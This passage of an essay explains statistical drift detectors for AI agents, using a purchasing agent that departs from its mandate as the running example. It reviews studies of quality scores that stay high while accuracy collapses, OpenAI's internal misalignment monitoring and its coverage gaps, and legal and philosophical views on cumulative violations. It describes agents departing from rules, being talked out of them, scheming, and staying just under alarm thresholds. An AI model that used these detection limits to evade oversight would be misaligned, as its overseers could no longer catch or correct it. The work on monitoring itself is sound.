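Changes that fade are also hard to detect. Liang and colleagues show that their guarantees still hold if the evidence per observation shrinks slowly after the change, but not if it shrinks as fast as 1/n, because the accumulated evidence then grows only logarithmically. An agent that departs often for a week and then gradually returns to normal may therefore never trigger an alarm, although its departures stay in the manager's permanent tally.

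### Other detectors

**A fixed window** is the easiest method to explain. The monitor counts departures in each batch of orders and raises an alarm if there are too many, as the manager would if she objected to twelve in a month. With that threshold, a sound agent with a 2% departure rate sets off a false alarm about once in 1,270 months. If the rate jumps to 6% at the start of a month, detection takes about 370 orders on average, and longer if the jump comes mid-month. A CUSUM with the same rate of false alarms takes about 280 orders. Reynolds and Stoumbos also found that a CUSUM updated after every item detects a changed proportion substantially faster than counting in batches does.

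Testing each batch separately leaves out the evidence from earlier months. This loss matters most when the change is small, and the method works better for large, sudden changes. The classic example is the Shewhart chart, which tests each observation or batch alone. According to Xie and colleagues, it has the highest probability of detecting a change at the moment it occurs, for a given rate of false alarms.

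**An exponentially weighted moving average**, or EWMA, is a fading tally scaled to estimate the current share of departures: Eₙ = λxₙ + (1 − λ)Eₙ₋₁, where xₙ is 1 for a departure and 0 for a clean order, and λ is now the weight of the latest order. With λ = 0.01, an order placed 100 orders ago has about 37% of the latest order's weight. The monitor does not need to specify the rate after the change, and a manager can easily read the result.

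The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure is closely related to the CUSUM, but it adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible starting points instead of keeping only the largest: Rₙ = (1 + Rₙ₋₁) × e^(Zₙ). A departure triples 1 + Rₙ₋₁, while a clean order reduces it by about 4%. According to *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009), the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure is optimal for changes that come after a very long time, while the CUSUM is optimal for Lorden's worst case.

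That would favour Shiryaev–Roberts for an agent that behaves well for years before it drifts. But *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (2017) tested both on data where each observation depended on the one before, and the CUSUM did better in every setting. As the required run length increased, the delays of both grew at the same rate. For the purchasing agent, the choice between the two probably matters less than the choice of p₁.

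### Why agent records are harder

These methods come from factories, where they were used on streams of similar items. In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, the statistician Yao Xie (2026) argues that language models in use need the same kind of monitoring, although their records are less regular. A model may be reliable at release and change later, because its developer updates it or because its users or the documents it retrieves change. Testing before release cannot detect such changes. Xie would therefore ask "Has the system's behavior changed?" as well as whether a single answer is good.

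Xie proposes turning each completed interaction into a score and applying a change detector to the sequence of scores. The score can depend on earlier interactions, so the purchasing agent's monitor can record a departure when the second half of a split order arrives. After an alarm, the company might recalibrate the system, have a person review it or suspend one of its features. Xie argues for this layer of monitoring but does not test it.

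**The formulas above assume that orders are independent.** But an agent may repeat what it has just done, or several departures may have the same cause. Mousavi and Reynolds calculated how this affects false alarms. In their example, 1% of items are defective, and a correlation of 0.1 between neighbouring items raises that chance to about 11% right after a defective item. This correlation cut the average run length from 29,249 to 12,661, and a correlation of 0.5 cut it to 2,271.

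In the earlier case of the supplier that closed for a week, nine orders in a row from the unlisted shop would add 9 × 1.099 = 9.89 to the total, enough to trigger an alarm at h = 9.21 even if the total started at zero.

Mousavi and Reynolds solve this by calculating each score from the probability of an observation given the previous one. With a correlation of 0.1 for the purchasing agent, a departure after a clean order still adds 1.099, but a departure right after another departure adds only 0.27. The nine orders then add about 3.2 in total. This works if the monitor has a good estimate of the correlation and each order depends only on the one before it. An agent's memory can connect orders that are weeks apart, so Xie suggests looking for changes in the distribution of scores given the whole past.

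**The mix of work can change.** Suppose the agent departs from its mandate on 1% of glove orders and 5% of orders for spare parts. If three-quarters of its orders are for gloves, its overall rate is 2%. If the workshop then installs new machines and spare parts become three-quarters of the orders, the rate rises to 4%, although the agent handles both kinds of order exactly as before. At that rate, the CUSUM would raise an alarm after about six months on average.

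The monitor can avoid this by using a separate old rate for each kind of order. If the CUSUM is meant to detect a tripling of both rates, every departure still adds 1.099, but a clean glove order subtracts 0.020 and a clean order for spare parts subtracts 0.111. The larger deduction offsets the more frequent departures expected in orders for spare parts. This works only for kinds of work the agent has done before, because the monitor has no old rate for a new kind.

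**The starting rate is often unknown.** Ross, Tasoulis and Adams (2012), in *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown*, call a known starting rate an idealisation. Assuming a rate that is too high or too low causes problems. For example, if the monitor assumes 2% but a sound agent's true rate has always been 4%, it will raise a false alarm after about 1,200 orders on average.

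Overestimating the starting rate can hide a real change. If an unlucky first month puts the estimate at 4% when the true rate is 2%, and the manager again wants to detect a tripling, the CUSUM compares 4% with 12%, and its break-even rate is 7.3%. A real jump to 6% would then produce no upward trend.

Ross and colleagues detect a change without estimating the starting rate. After each observation, their method divides the record at every possible point and compares the parts before and after it. Suppose the agent made 8 departures in its first 400 orders and 12 in the next 200. If the rate never changed, every arrangement of the 20 departures among the 600 orders is equally likely. By Fisher's exact test, the chance that at least 12 of them fall in the last 200 is then about 1.2%, whatever the true rate is. The method takes the strongest result from all the divisions and compares it with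 a threshold that allows for the repeated testing.

In simulations, the method performed comparably to a CUSUM that was given both rates. When events were rare, it raised false alarms less often than intended. Designed for an average run length of 500 observations before a false alarm, it averaged 622 at an event rate of 5% and 971 at 1%. Most agents probably depart from their mandates at these rates or lower, so a monitor may get fewer false alarms than planned but also take longer to detect a real change.

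The starting distribution is even harder to specify when the monitor reads text rather than counting departures. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) describes the classical assumptions as impractical for such data and uses detectors based on betting instead.

None of these methods helps if the record contains no stable period to compare with. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the models' performance began to decline at the first turn of the dialogues it studied, so the data meant to define normal behaviour already contained the decline. For an agent like that, p₀ has to be the share of departures the manager will accept. The CUSUM then tests whether the agent is meeting her standard, and an alarm no longer implies that the agent's behaviour has changed.

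## How well drift detectors work on language models

The purchasing agent is a convenient case for a change detector because its departures are easy to count. Departures are harder to count in much of the other work companies give language models. For example, a model that keeps a ledger over a long conversation produces pages of plausible text, people may not check its answers until much later, and the job can be over in a hundred exchanges.

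### Standard tools

Besides the CUSUM, engineers who monitor machine-learning systems often use DDM, ADWIN and the population stability index, all of which are older than today's language models.

DDM, the Drift Detection Method that Gama and colleagues published in 2004, follows an error rate. After i observations, the rate is pᵢ and its standard deviation is sᵢ = √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/i). The method stores both values from the moment when their sum was lowest, as pₘᵢₙ and sₘᵢₙ, and compares later values with two levels:

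- warning: pᵢ + sᵢ ≥ pₘᵢₙ + 2sₘᵢₙ
- drift: pᵢ + sᵢ ≥ pₘᵢₙ + 3sₘᵢₙ

A system that learns from data starts saving recent examples at the warning level and retrains on them at the drift level. For an agent, the warning could prompt someone to read the log before anyone suspends the agent.

Suppose the purchasing agent's sum was lowest after 400 orders, 8 of them departures. The stored rate is then 2% and the stored deviation 0.7%, which puts the warning level at 3.4% and the drift level at 4.1%. If the rate jumps to 6%, the agent reaches the warning level after about 80 more orders and the drift level after about 210. The CUSUM with the strict threshold needed 344 orders, but it came with a guarantee about false alarms, which DDM lacks.

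DDM also handles rare events badly. It usually starts after 30 observations, and an agent with a steady 2% departure rate has a 55% chance of making no departures in its first 30 orders. In that case both stored values are zero, so both levels are zero, and the next departure raises a full drift alarm.

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, is a 2007 method by Bifet and Gavaldà. It keeps a window of recent observations and looks for a point that splits the window into two parts with clearly different averages. When it finds one, it drops the older part. The averages have to differ by more than

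ε = √((2/m)·σ²·ln(2/δ′)) + (2/(3m))·ln(2/δ′).

Here σ² is the variance in the window, and m = 1/(1/n₀ + 1/n₁) for parts with n₀ and n₁ observations. δ is the accepted chance of a false cut, and in practice δ′ = δ/ln n for a window of n observations, to allow for the many splits tested. The window grows while nothing changes and shrinks after a change, so nobody has to choose its length or specify a rate. With δ at 5%, a purchasing agent that had spent ten months at 2% would cause a cut after about 430 orders at 6%. 6% then becomes ADWIN's baseline, so the manager has to record the alarm outside the detector.

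The population stability index, or PSI, comes from credit scoring, where lenders use it to check whether this year's applicants still resemble the ones they built a scoring model on. It sorts observations into categories and compares each category's old share p with its new share q:

PSI = (q₁ − p₁)·ln(q₁/p₁) + (q₂ − p₂)·ln(q₂/p₂) + …

The population stability index (PSI) equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the old distribution to the new one plus the divergence from the new to the old. By lenders' rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.10 means no important change, 0.10 to 0.25 means a moderate one, and anything higher means a major one. Nobody derived these cut-offs from a target false-alarm rate.

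The PSI cut-offs give the wrong answers for the purchasing agent. A rise in departures from 2% to 6% has a PSI of 0.046, which counts as no important change, while a harmless shift from 50% gloves to 70% gloves has a PSI of 0.17, which is above the 0.10 cut-off. The cut-offs also don't depend on the number of observations. If the monitor sorts 200 orders a month into ten categories and compares two months, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.09, and a sound agent's PSI exceeds 0.10 in about a third of months. With 20,000 orders a month, the average would be 0.0009.

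To monitor a system that produces text, drift detectors need something measurable to track. According to *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, the most common practice is to have a language model grade the outputs and to track the grades over time. Someone has to decide beforehand what the grader looks for, so a change that the grading scheme does not cover will not affect the grades.

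### A precedent from fund management

Investors have for some time used a CUSUM to monitor human agents, namely fund managers with a mandate to beat a benchmark such as a stock index. Monthly results vary so much that luck can hide a manager's lack of skill for decades. A common claim is that it takes 40 years to establish whether a fund beats its benchmark. That figure follows if a fund's lead averages 1 percentage point a year with a standard deviation of about 3.2 points, because it then takes about 40 years for the average to reach two standard errors above zero.

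Philips, Yashchin and Stein (2003) showed that a CUSUM can detect in 40 months that a manager is merely matching the benchmark, and can detect underperformance sooner.

It takes 40 years to establish that a manager has skill, while 40 months is the delay before an alarm that may be false. Suppose a good manager's average yearly lead over the benchmark is half the standard deviation of that lead. A CUSUM that takes an average of 40 months to detect a manager with no lead would then raise a false alarm about the good manager after about seven years on average. It would detect a manager who trails the benchmark by the same margin in about two years.

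With one false alarm in seven years, an alarm alone would be a poor reason to dismiss a manager. Philips and his colleagues recommended the method to investors who oversee many managers, to help them decide which ones to examine. They also had an advantage that monitors of language models often lack, because every fund reports its return and the market provides a benchmark.

### Quality scores that stay high while accuracy collapses

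The operator of a deployed model usually doesn't know the right answer to each question, so they have to rely on other signs of quality. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, the computer engineer Ali Şenol tested whether such signs give a warning.

Şenol built conversations of 100 turns in which a model had to track changes to a budget, the stock in several warehouses, the volumes in laboratory containers or a chain of project milestones. Each turn reported events, such as a delivery or a correction, and asked one question. A program computed the correct answer. The models were GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B, and he adjusted the difficulty for each so that none started near 0% or 100% accuracy. Each model went through 30 conversations twice, once seeing the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier answers, and once seeing only the current turn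 and a correct summary of the current state.

With the full conversation, accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after the twentieth, in nearly the same way for all three models. With the summary, accuracy averaged 65% to 71% over turns 21 to 100. When the questions stayed easy throughout, accuracy over those turns was 10–14% with the full conversation and 82–86% with the summary.

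For GPT-4o-mini, Şenol also computed three scores that do not require knowing the right answer. Consistency is how often repeated attempts at the same question agree. Coherence is high when successive steps of the model's reasoning do not contradict each other. Stability is how similarly the repeated attempts are worded.

| Score (GPT-4o-mini, full conversation) | Turns 1–5 | Turns 81–100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
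| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Consistency | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Coherence | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Stability | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Stability rose as the model failed. Consistency also rose between turns 6 and 15, while accuracy halved, and fell only after most of the accuracy had been lost. This is likely because a model with a wrong figure for the stock in warehouse B can reason from it without contradicting itself and reach the same wrong answer every time. The agent that leaves delivery charges out of its $500 cap would score just as well, because it applies the same misreading to every order.

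A separate experiment, in which the models received 48 short maths problems piece by piece, gave a similar result. When the models' own earlier replies stayed in the context, GPT-4o-mini's success rate fell from 90% to 69% and Mistral-7B's from 35% to 6%. None of the three scores was detectably associated with failure, although the sample was too small to rule out a weak association.

The detectors did no better than the scores. Şenol ran CUSUM, DDM, ADWIN and two other detectors on averages over 20 turns, and looked for alarms within 33 turns of a scheduled change in difficulty. The conversations with full history had no stable period to compare with. In most configurations, no threshold on accuracy kept false alarms in those conversations to 5%, and detectors on the other scores caught at most 11% of the changes.

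The versions with a correct summary tested the detectors more fairly, because accuracy in them changed only when the difficulty did. Şenol developed rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to the other models. A CUSUM on accuracy caught 6 of 18 changes for Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 for Gemma 3 12B. A rule based on coherence caught 11 for Llama and 16 for Gemma, but of the 12 conversations where nothing had changed, it also raised alarms in 6 for Llama and 3 for Gemma.

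The design caused part of this failure. The monitor needed 20 turns to fill its window and then ignored the next 20 values, so it could not raise an alarm before turn 40, six turns after the earliest scheduled change. Şenol's version of ADWIN never raised an alarm because it omitted the variance term from the formula for ε, though correcting the formula did not change any conclusion.

In a later check he removed the delay by comparing each turn with the first 30. A CUSUM on accuracy then caught 13 to 15 of the 18 changes in each model. Its threshold was set on GPT-4o-mini, where it caused no false alarms, but the same threshold caused false alarms in 3 of the 12 unchanged Llama conversations. Tracking accuracy also requires the right answers, which a company would rarely have. The CUSUM on coherence does not need them, but it caught only 5 to 8 changes. When both raised an alarm, the coherence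 alarm typically came 27 turns later for Llama and 10 turns later for Gemma.

A threshold's performance on one model is therefore weak evidence of how well it will work on another. SAFETYDRIFT's 94.7% detection rate also came from a single model. A company that upgrades its agent's model would have to test its detector again.

The three models were well behind the strongest available. Şenol tried a stronger one, Gemma 4 31B, but it did too well even at the hardest difficulty level, so a collapse within twenty turns is weak evidence about the best current agents. The tasks also measured mistakes, and an agent can depart from its mandate without making any. The warning about the scores carries over best, because they measure whether answers agree with one another, whether the model is weak or strong.

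Şenol recommends keeping the state of a task outside the conversation, in a store that software can verify, and sending the relevant part with each request. He also suggests, but did not test, putting the same question to a model that has not seen the conversation and comparing the answers. For the purchasing agent, the monitor could show the mandate and the current order to a fresh copy of the model and ask whether the order is allowed.

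### How little one conversation can show

Some of the missed changes were too small for any detector to find in 100 turns. Şenol derives the smallest drop in accuracy that a simple threshold can detect. Let accuracy be p₀ before the change and p₁ = p₀ − δ after it, and let σ₀ and σ₁ be the standard deviations of a single answer, √(p(1 − p)). If the monitor averages the last W turns of m conversations, it can detect the drop only if

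δ ≥ (z₁₋ₐ·σ₀ + z_b·σ₁) / √(mW),

where a is the accepted chance of a false alarm, b is the required chance of detection, and the z values come from the normal distribution. For a = 5% and b = 80%, they are 1.645 and 0.84. With p₀ = 0.8, a window of 20 turns and a single conversation, the right-hand side is (1.645 × 0.40 + 0.84 × 0.50)/√20, or 0.24. A model would have to fall from 80% to 56% before the monitor could expect to detect the change.

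That figure is for a monitor that checks the data only once. A monitor that checks after every turn from 34 to 100 needs a stricter threshold at each check to keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%. Şenol also simulated the detectors he had used, and the last column of the table gives the approximate drop they caught within 33 turns in 80% of runs.

| Conversations pooled | Smallest drop, one look | Smallest drop, 67 looks | Drop caught in simulation |
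| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
| 18 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.1 |

The scheduled changes in his conversations were between 0.1 and 0.3, so a monitor had little chance of detecting them in a single conversation. When he pooled six conversations, a CUSUM on accuracy caught all three kinds of change in both Llama and Gemma. It also raised a false alarm in one of the four pools without a change, but four pools are too few to establish a rate. Even if a detector raises no alarm in n unchanged runs, its false-alarm rate could be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n) at 95% confidence, which is 78% for two runs and 22% for twelve.

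Pooling data across runs works when the same cause affects all of them. A new model, a change in how the software condenses an agent's memory, or an edit to a shared prompt will affect all of a company's agents at about the same time, and a drop that can't be detected in any single conversation may be detectable in eighteen pooled together.

Pooling works badly when one agent has drifted and the others have not. If one of eighteen agents falls from 80% to 30% accuracy, the pooled average falls by 0.5/18, or about 0.028, but the smallest drop the pool can detect is 0.05. If one customer talked one shop's agent out of its rules, the average across all shops would not reveal it. An alarm from the pool also doesn't show which agents drifted, since a pooled drop of 0.1 could mean that every agent got slightly worse or that four of the eighteen got much worse. The manager would have to look at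 the agents separately before blaming one, which brings back the problem of small samples.

An agent that works for months can also provide a larger sample by itself. The formula treats 360 turns from one agent the same as 20 turns from each of eighteen agents, so a long record can reveal a drop of 0.05 in a single agent. Detection takes longer, however, because the agent has to complete 360 turns at the lower level to fill the window. Like the CUSUM formulas, this one assumes independent observations.

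### Betting on what has changed

A broad measure, such as the similarity of this month's text to last month's, can pick up changes a simple count would miss, but it responds slowly. In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Siyu Zhou and colleagues let the detector change its measure as data arrive, which would normally invalidate any guarantee about false alarms.

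They keep a guarantee by turning detection into a betting game. Before each observation, a program called the bettor chooses a function f that it expects to be higher after a change than before. When the observation X arrives, the return is r = f(X) minus the average of f over a calibration set, which is a sample of data from before monitoring began. The bettor's wealth then becomes

Mₜ = (1 + Mₜ₋₁)(1 + λrₜ),

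where the added 1 is a fresh dollar for each observation and λ is the size of the stake. This is the Shiryaev–Roberts rule with the likelihood ratio replaced by the outcome of a bet. If nothing has changed, the returns average zero however cleverly the bettor chooses, so its expected wealth is just the number of dollars it has received. A detector that raises an alarm when wealth reaches 10,000 therefore has an average run length of at least 10,000 observations. The bettor may use everything it has seen so far, provided that it settles on f before the next observation and never looks at the calibration set.

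The guarantee would be exact if the bettor knew the true average of f before the change. With a calibration set, it holds only in the limit as the set grows. In the researchers' simulations, a calibration set of 30 observations was enough, but with 10 observations and a target of 10,000, false alarms came sooner than intended.

Thirty calibration orders would be too few when departures are rare. Suppose f is 1 for a departure and 0 for a clean order, and λ is 0.5, the value that Zhou and colleagues used. If a sound agent departs on 2% of orders, a sample of 30 has a 55% chance of containing no departures. The calibration average would then be zero, no order would reduce the bettor's wealth, and the sound agent would set off a false alarm after roughly 500 orders. With a calibration set large enough to give the correct average of 2%, a departure multiplies the wealth by 1.49 and a clean order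 by 0.99. If the departure rate jumps to 6% when the bettor has almost no wealth, the alarm takes about 350 orders, roughly as many as the CUSUM needs with the same guarantee.

The researchers compared several bettors with fixed monitors. One bettor used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the content of a text or picture. Another bet on the answers to yes-or-no questions that GPT-4.1-mini proposed about the data, such as whether a review mentions a restaurant's atmosphere. A third combined the two methods.

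| Data | Change | Fastest monitors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restaurant reviews | Mentions of ambiance rise from 52% to 88% | Questions, then the combination |
| Bird photographs | Yellow bills rise from 17% to 64%, or white crowns from 30% to 95% | The combination, then questions |
| Clinical notes drafted by AI | An update of the drafting model | The combination and embeddings |

On the reviews, the bettor with questions detected the change only slightly later than a monitor given the true difference between the old and new data. A fixed monitor given a written description of the change was slow to detect it, so knowing what will change helps little if the description translates poorly into numbers. The fixed monitor did better on the yellow bills, where it roughly matched the bettor that used embeddings.

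These changes were large and sudden. Each review or photograph carried between 11 and 36 times as much evidence, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, as one of the purchasing agent's orders does after a jump from 2% to 6%. The streams were also short, with at most 300 observations after the change. Nobody has shown that an adaptive bettor would detect a slow rise in rare departures, which would give it little to learn from. Zhou and colleagues also did not simulate false alarms for the bettor with questions, but they argue that it inherits the guarantee because it uses the same procedure as the others.

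The clinical notes came from rheumatologists at the University of California, San Francisco, and covered the 60 days before and after a known update. The monitors compared each AI draft with the doctor's edits. In one run, the bettor arrived at a question about irrelevant material, such as introductory sentences. The share of drafts containing it fell from 93% to 60%, and many of the doctors agreed that the notes had improved. The alarm was correct, but the principal would welcome the change. The hospital's AI team found the bettor's questions more useful than an alarm alone because they gave people somewhere to start. A run of 250 notes costs about $13.59, or roughly five cents a note.

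### OpenAI's monitor for its own agents

OpenAI monitors its internal coding agents with a method closer to auditing than to change detection. According to IT Brief UK, as of March 2026 the model GPT-5.4 Thinking reviewed each session within 30 minutes of its end, classified any suspicious behaviour by type and severity, and alerted staff, who investigated. Less than 0.1% of the traffic went unmonitored, mostly in unusual or local set-ups.

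In five months, the monitor reviewed tens of millions of sessions. None in real use reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming against the user. About 1,000 reached the moderate level, many of them because staff were testing the system. That is fewer than one session in 10,000, or about seven alerts a day for people to review.

The monitor caught every case that employees had reported independently, and others they had missed. But employees report only what they happen to see, and OpenAI could not yet measure how many cases the monitor missed. The monitor raised no severe alerts in 20 million sessions, so by the formula for unchanged runs, the rate of severe alerts is probably below 1.5 per ten million sessions. The true rate of severe cases could be twice that if the monitor catches only half of them.

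The alerts could also feed a change detector. At about 200 alerts a month, chance variation is about 14, so OpenAI could detect a rise to 250 across all its agents within a month if the alerts were independent and staff had removed their own tests from the count. It could not do the same for one agent, because with fewer than one alert in 10,000 sessions, most agents would never produce a second alert. The count would also exclude small departures below the moderate level.

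A change in coverage can change the number of alerts, just as a change in behaviour can. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes three weeks that summer when an employee of the evaluator METR and one of Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, worked inside OpenAI to examine how much of the agents' work the system monitored. METR estimated that the system, as it stood on and before 21 July, covered roughly 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026). The March figure was for coding agents in standard set-ups, so the two figures need not conflict. OpenAI was expanding the system at the time, and if coverage rose from 75% to 94%, alerts would rise by about a quarter even if every agent behaved as before.

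OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the layers the system had by October, in order: probes of a model's internal activity, a reviewing model, an investigating agent, an automated investigation and a human response. The company now tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, which is a way to estimate the misses it could not measure in March.

OpenAI has also extended monitoring to all outside use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools, which takes significant computing power. But it reports that Astra is harder to monitor than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If alerts fell after a switch from Sol to Astra, it would be unclear from the count alone whether the agents had improved or the monitor was missing more.

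## When a series of acts counts as one violation

A tally shows that the purchasing agent has departed from the mandate forty times, and a CUSUM can show that the rate of departures has risen, but neither shows whether the forty together violate the mandate. The manager would have let any one of them pass, and it is hard to see how one more order of the same kind could change her mind.

### The puzzle of the small step

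Written as an argument, the difficulty has two premises and a conclusion:

- One trivial departure is not a violation.
- If some number of trivial departures is not a violation, adding one more does not make it a violation.
- Therefore no number of trivial departures is a violation.

By the opening premise, one departure is not a violation. Applying the other premise once extends that verdict to two departures, and applying it thirty-nine times extends it to the agent's forty. By the same reasoning, the agent could buy every item from unlisted shops for ten years without violating a mandate to use approved suppliers. Philosophers call this kind of argument a sorites, or the paradox of the heap, after the argument that a single grain is a heap because taking one grain from a heap always leaves a heap.

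A strict manager could deny that trivial departures are harmless and call the $506 order a violation. But she would then have objected four times in the first month to an agent she was happy with. Most replies grant that trivial departures are harmless and dispute the step from one number to the next.

According to one reply, there is a sharp line, but nobody can know where it is. For some number n, n departures are not a violation and n + 1 are. This lets us keep standard logic, but it is hard to say what would fix the line at 23 rather than 24. The only practical guidance it gives the manager is a reason to distrust her feeling that the next departure cannot matter.

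Another reply is that some totals are borderline. Four departures in 1,000 orders are clearly not a violation, 400 clearly are, and for some numbers in between neither answer is correct. The usual objection is that the borderline zone needs edges too, so the same puzzle arises over where it begins. A monitor can still use the zone by referring borderline totals to the manager instead of deciding them, and it matters little whether referrals start at fifteen departures or sixteen.

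The remaining reply is to set the limit by decision. A British driver faces disqualification at 12 penalty points, although nobody believes that the twelfth point makes a driver dangerous. The assumption that one more point makes no difference fails at 12 because Parliament chose 12. The manager can also choose a number, because the mandate is hers. However, an agent one departure below her limit has committed no violation, and someone steering the agent can stop there on purpose.

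### The self-torturer

Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990) raises a problem similar to the heap, but about what to do rather than how to apply a word. In the version described in Tenenbaum and Raffman's *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2012), a person wears a device that gives her a constant electric shock, at first too weak to feel. Each time she chooses to turn the dial up one setting, she receives $100,000, but she can never turn it back. Neighbouring settings feel the same to her, but the highest ones are unbearable.

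Three claims about her seem true but cannot all be true under the standard theory of rational choice: she would take the money for any single turn, she would give back all the money and more at some high setting to return to zero, and neither preference is irrational. The theory requires preferences to be transitive, so someone who prefers each setting to the one before must also prefer the last to the first.

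The purchasing manager can get into the same position. Each small departure she reads about has cost the company a few dollars, and raising it would take her ten minutes. Letting it pass looks better every time, but after five months she wishes she had spoken up at the start.

Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy defend the standard theory by denying that neighbouring settings are the same. Suppose the self-torturer first tries the settings many times in random order and describes the pain each time. She might call one setting "slightly painful" on 96.3% of trials and the next on 96%. That difference is evidence that the next setting hurts a little more, and at some point the extra pain outweighs the extra money. A change detector likewise uses many observations to find a difference too small to notice in one.

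Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that she may care only about how she feels now. They also give a case where better measurement would not help. If each cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer, a smoker faces the same choice every time, and there is no particular cigarette at which the risk starts to outweigh the pleasure. Some of the agent's departures are like this. Suppose each purchase from an unlisted shop has a 0.5% chance of bringing in a faulty part that damages a machine. The chance of damage over 24 such purchases is 1 − 0.995²⁴, or about 11%, but the twenty-fourth purchase is no riskier than the first.

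Their own solution starts from what they call vague projects, those with no definite point of completion. A life without serious pain is one, because no single turn of the dial ruins it. Someone with this project has to stop before the pain becomes serious, but there is no particular turn she must refuse. On this view, the manager can let the eleventh or twelfth departure pass without making a mistake, but she does make one if she never stops.

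One objection is simple arithmetic. If forty departures cost the company $2,000 and forty interruptions would have cost $1,200, the average departure cost $50 and the average interruption would have cost $30. At least one departure was therefore worth an interruption, and the manager merely misjudged the costs. Tenenbaum and Raffman deny that the value of a whole series must divide among its steps in this way. Money does, but the loss of a cap that everyone takes seriously probably doesn't, because no single order destroys the cap.

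In *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, Elson argues that Tenenbaum and Raffman's case against the standard theory of choice fails for the self-torturer and for most vague projects. If vague projects only produce instances of the heap paradox, they give no special reason to revise that theory. According to White (2017), the most common answer is to make a reasonable plan at the outset about when to stop, and then keep to it. He finds both this approach and Tenenbaum and Raffman's incomplete. A defender of plans has to explain what makes a stopping point reasonable, and why anyone should stop there when one more step still looks harmless.

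The manager can overcome the second difficulty more easily than the self-torturer can, because she can write down a limit before the first departure and leave the counting to a monitor that does not reconsider each order on its merits. Choosing a reasonable limit is harder. The law is more helpful here than the theory of choice, because courts have had to decide which acts to add together and what the total amounts to.

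### One timely act and the acts before it

Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination at work. An employee who wants to sue must first file a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a federal agency, within 180 or 300 days of the unlawful practice, depending on the state. If the practice consists of many small acts over several years, a court has to decide whether the old ones still count.

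The US Supreme Court treated a series of acts as one violation in *National Railroad Passenger Corporation v. Morgan* (2002). Abner Morgan, a Black man, had worked for the railway company Amtrak since August 1990. He filed a discrimination charge on 27 February 1995, and Amtrak fired him four days later. He alleged that managers had disciplined him more harshly than others, kept him out of an apprenticeship and used racial slurs. The 300-day limit for filing reached back only to 3 May 1994, and many of the incidents were older.

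The trial court excluded those incidents because Morgan had believed at the time that he was suffering discrimination and could have complained then. The appeals court allowed them because it found them "sufficiently related" to the recent ones.

The Supreme Court rejected both approaches and divided the claims by type. A discrete act, such as firing someone or refusing a promotion, happens on a particular day and is unlawful by itself. Each act starts its own filing period, and a claim over a recent act does not make a claim over an older one timely, even if the two acts are closely related. Morgan could claim for a suspension, a denial of training and a false accusation within the 300 days, but not for similar acts before that. He could still use the earlier acts as background evidence. All nine justices agreed on this part.

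A hostile work environment is different because it consists of repeated conduct, and a single insult may not be unlawful. To decide whether one exists, a court considers all the circumstances, including how often the conduct occurred, how severe it was, whether it was threatening or humiliating, and whether it interfered with the employee's work. The Court held, five to four, that the acts together form one unlawful practice. The employee must file a charge within a set time after that practice, so the charge is on time if any act that is part of the practice falls within the period. A court can then consider the whole series.

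In the Court's first example, hostile acts occur on days 1 to 400, and the employee files a charge on day 401. In its second, the acts occur on days 1 to 100, stop for 300 days and resume with a single act on day 401. In both cases, the employee can recover for the first hundred days, even if she knew on day 100 that she had a claim. But she cannot recover for the earlier acts if the act on day 401 is unrelated to them or if something, such as action by the employer, ended the series in between. An employer can also defend itself by showing that the employee delayed unreasonably and that the delay harmed the employer.

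O'Connor (2002), dissenting on this point in *National Railroad Passenger Corporation v. Abner Morgan Jr*, accepted that a hostile environment is a single cumulative wrong but denied that one recent act should therefore let an employee recover for all the earlier ones. She argued that a hostile environment occurs anew every day, so a court can count only the days within the filing period. Otherwise an employee could put up with ten years of harassment and sue in the eleventh, when witnesses have gone and memories have faded. She pointed to competition law and federal racketeering law, under which a new act lets the victim recover for the harm it causes but generally not for the harm from old acts.

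The purchasing agent example shows the drawback of each position. Suppose the manager regards 25 related departures as a violation, and the monitor counts only the last two months, much as O'Connor would. The monitor finds 22 at the end of month five, and if the agent continues at twelve a month, the count stays at 24 and the monitor never finds a violation. A monitor that counts everything, as the majority would, finds 40 at the end of month five. But a sound agent with a steady four departures a month would also reach 25, in its seventh month. The majority's rule avoids this problem because whether an environment was hostile depends partly on how frequent the acts were. A monitor that keeps the whole record should likewise judge the rate as well as the number.

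### Which acts belong together

After *Morgan*, much depends on whether the acts belong to one series. The Fifth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, set out how to decide this in *Panagiota Heath v. Southern University System Fdn* (2017).

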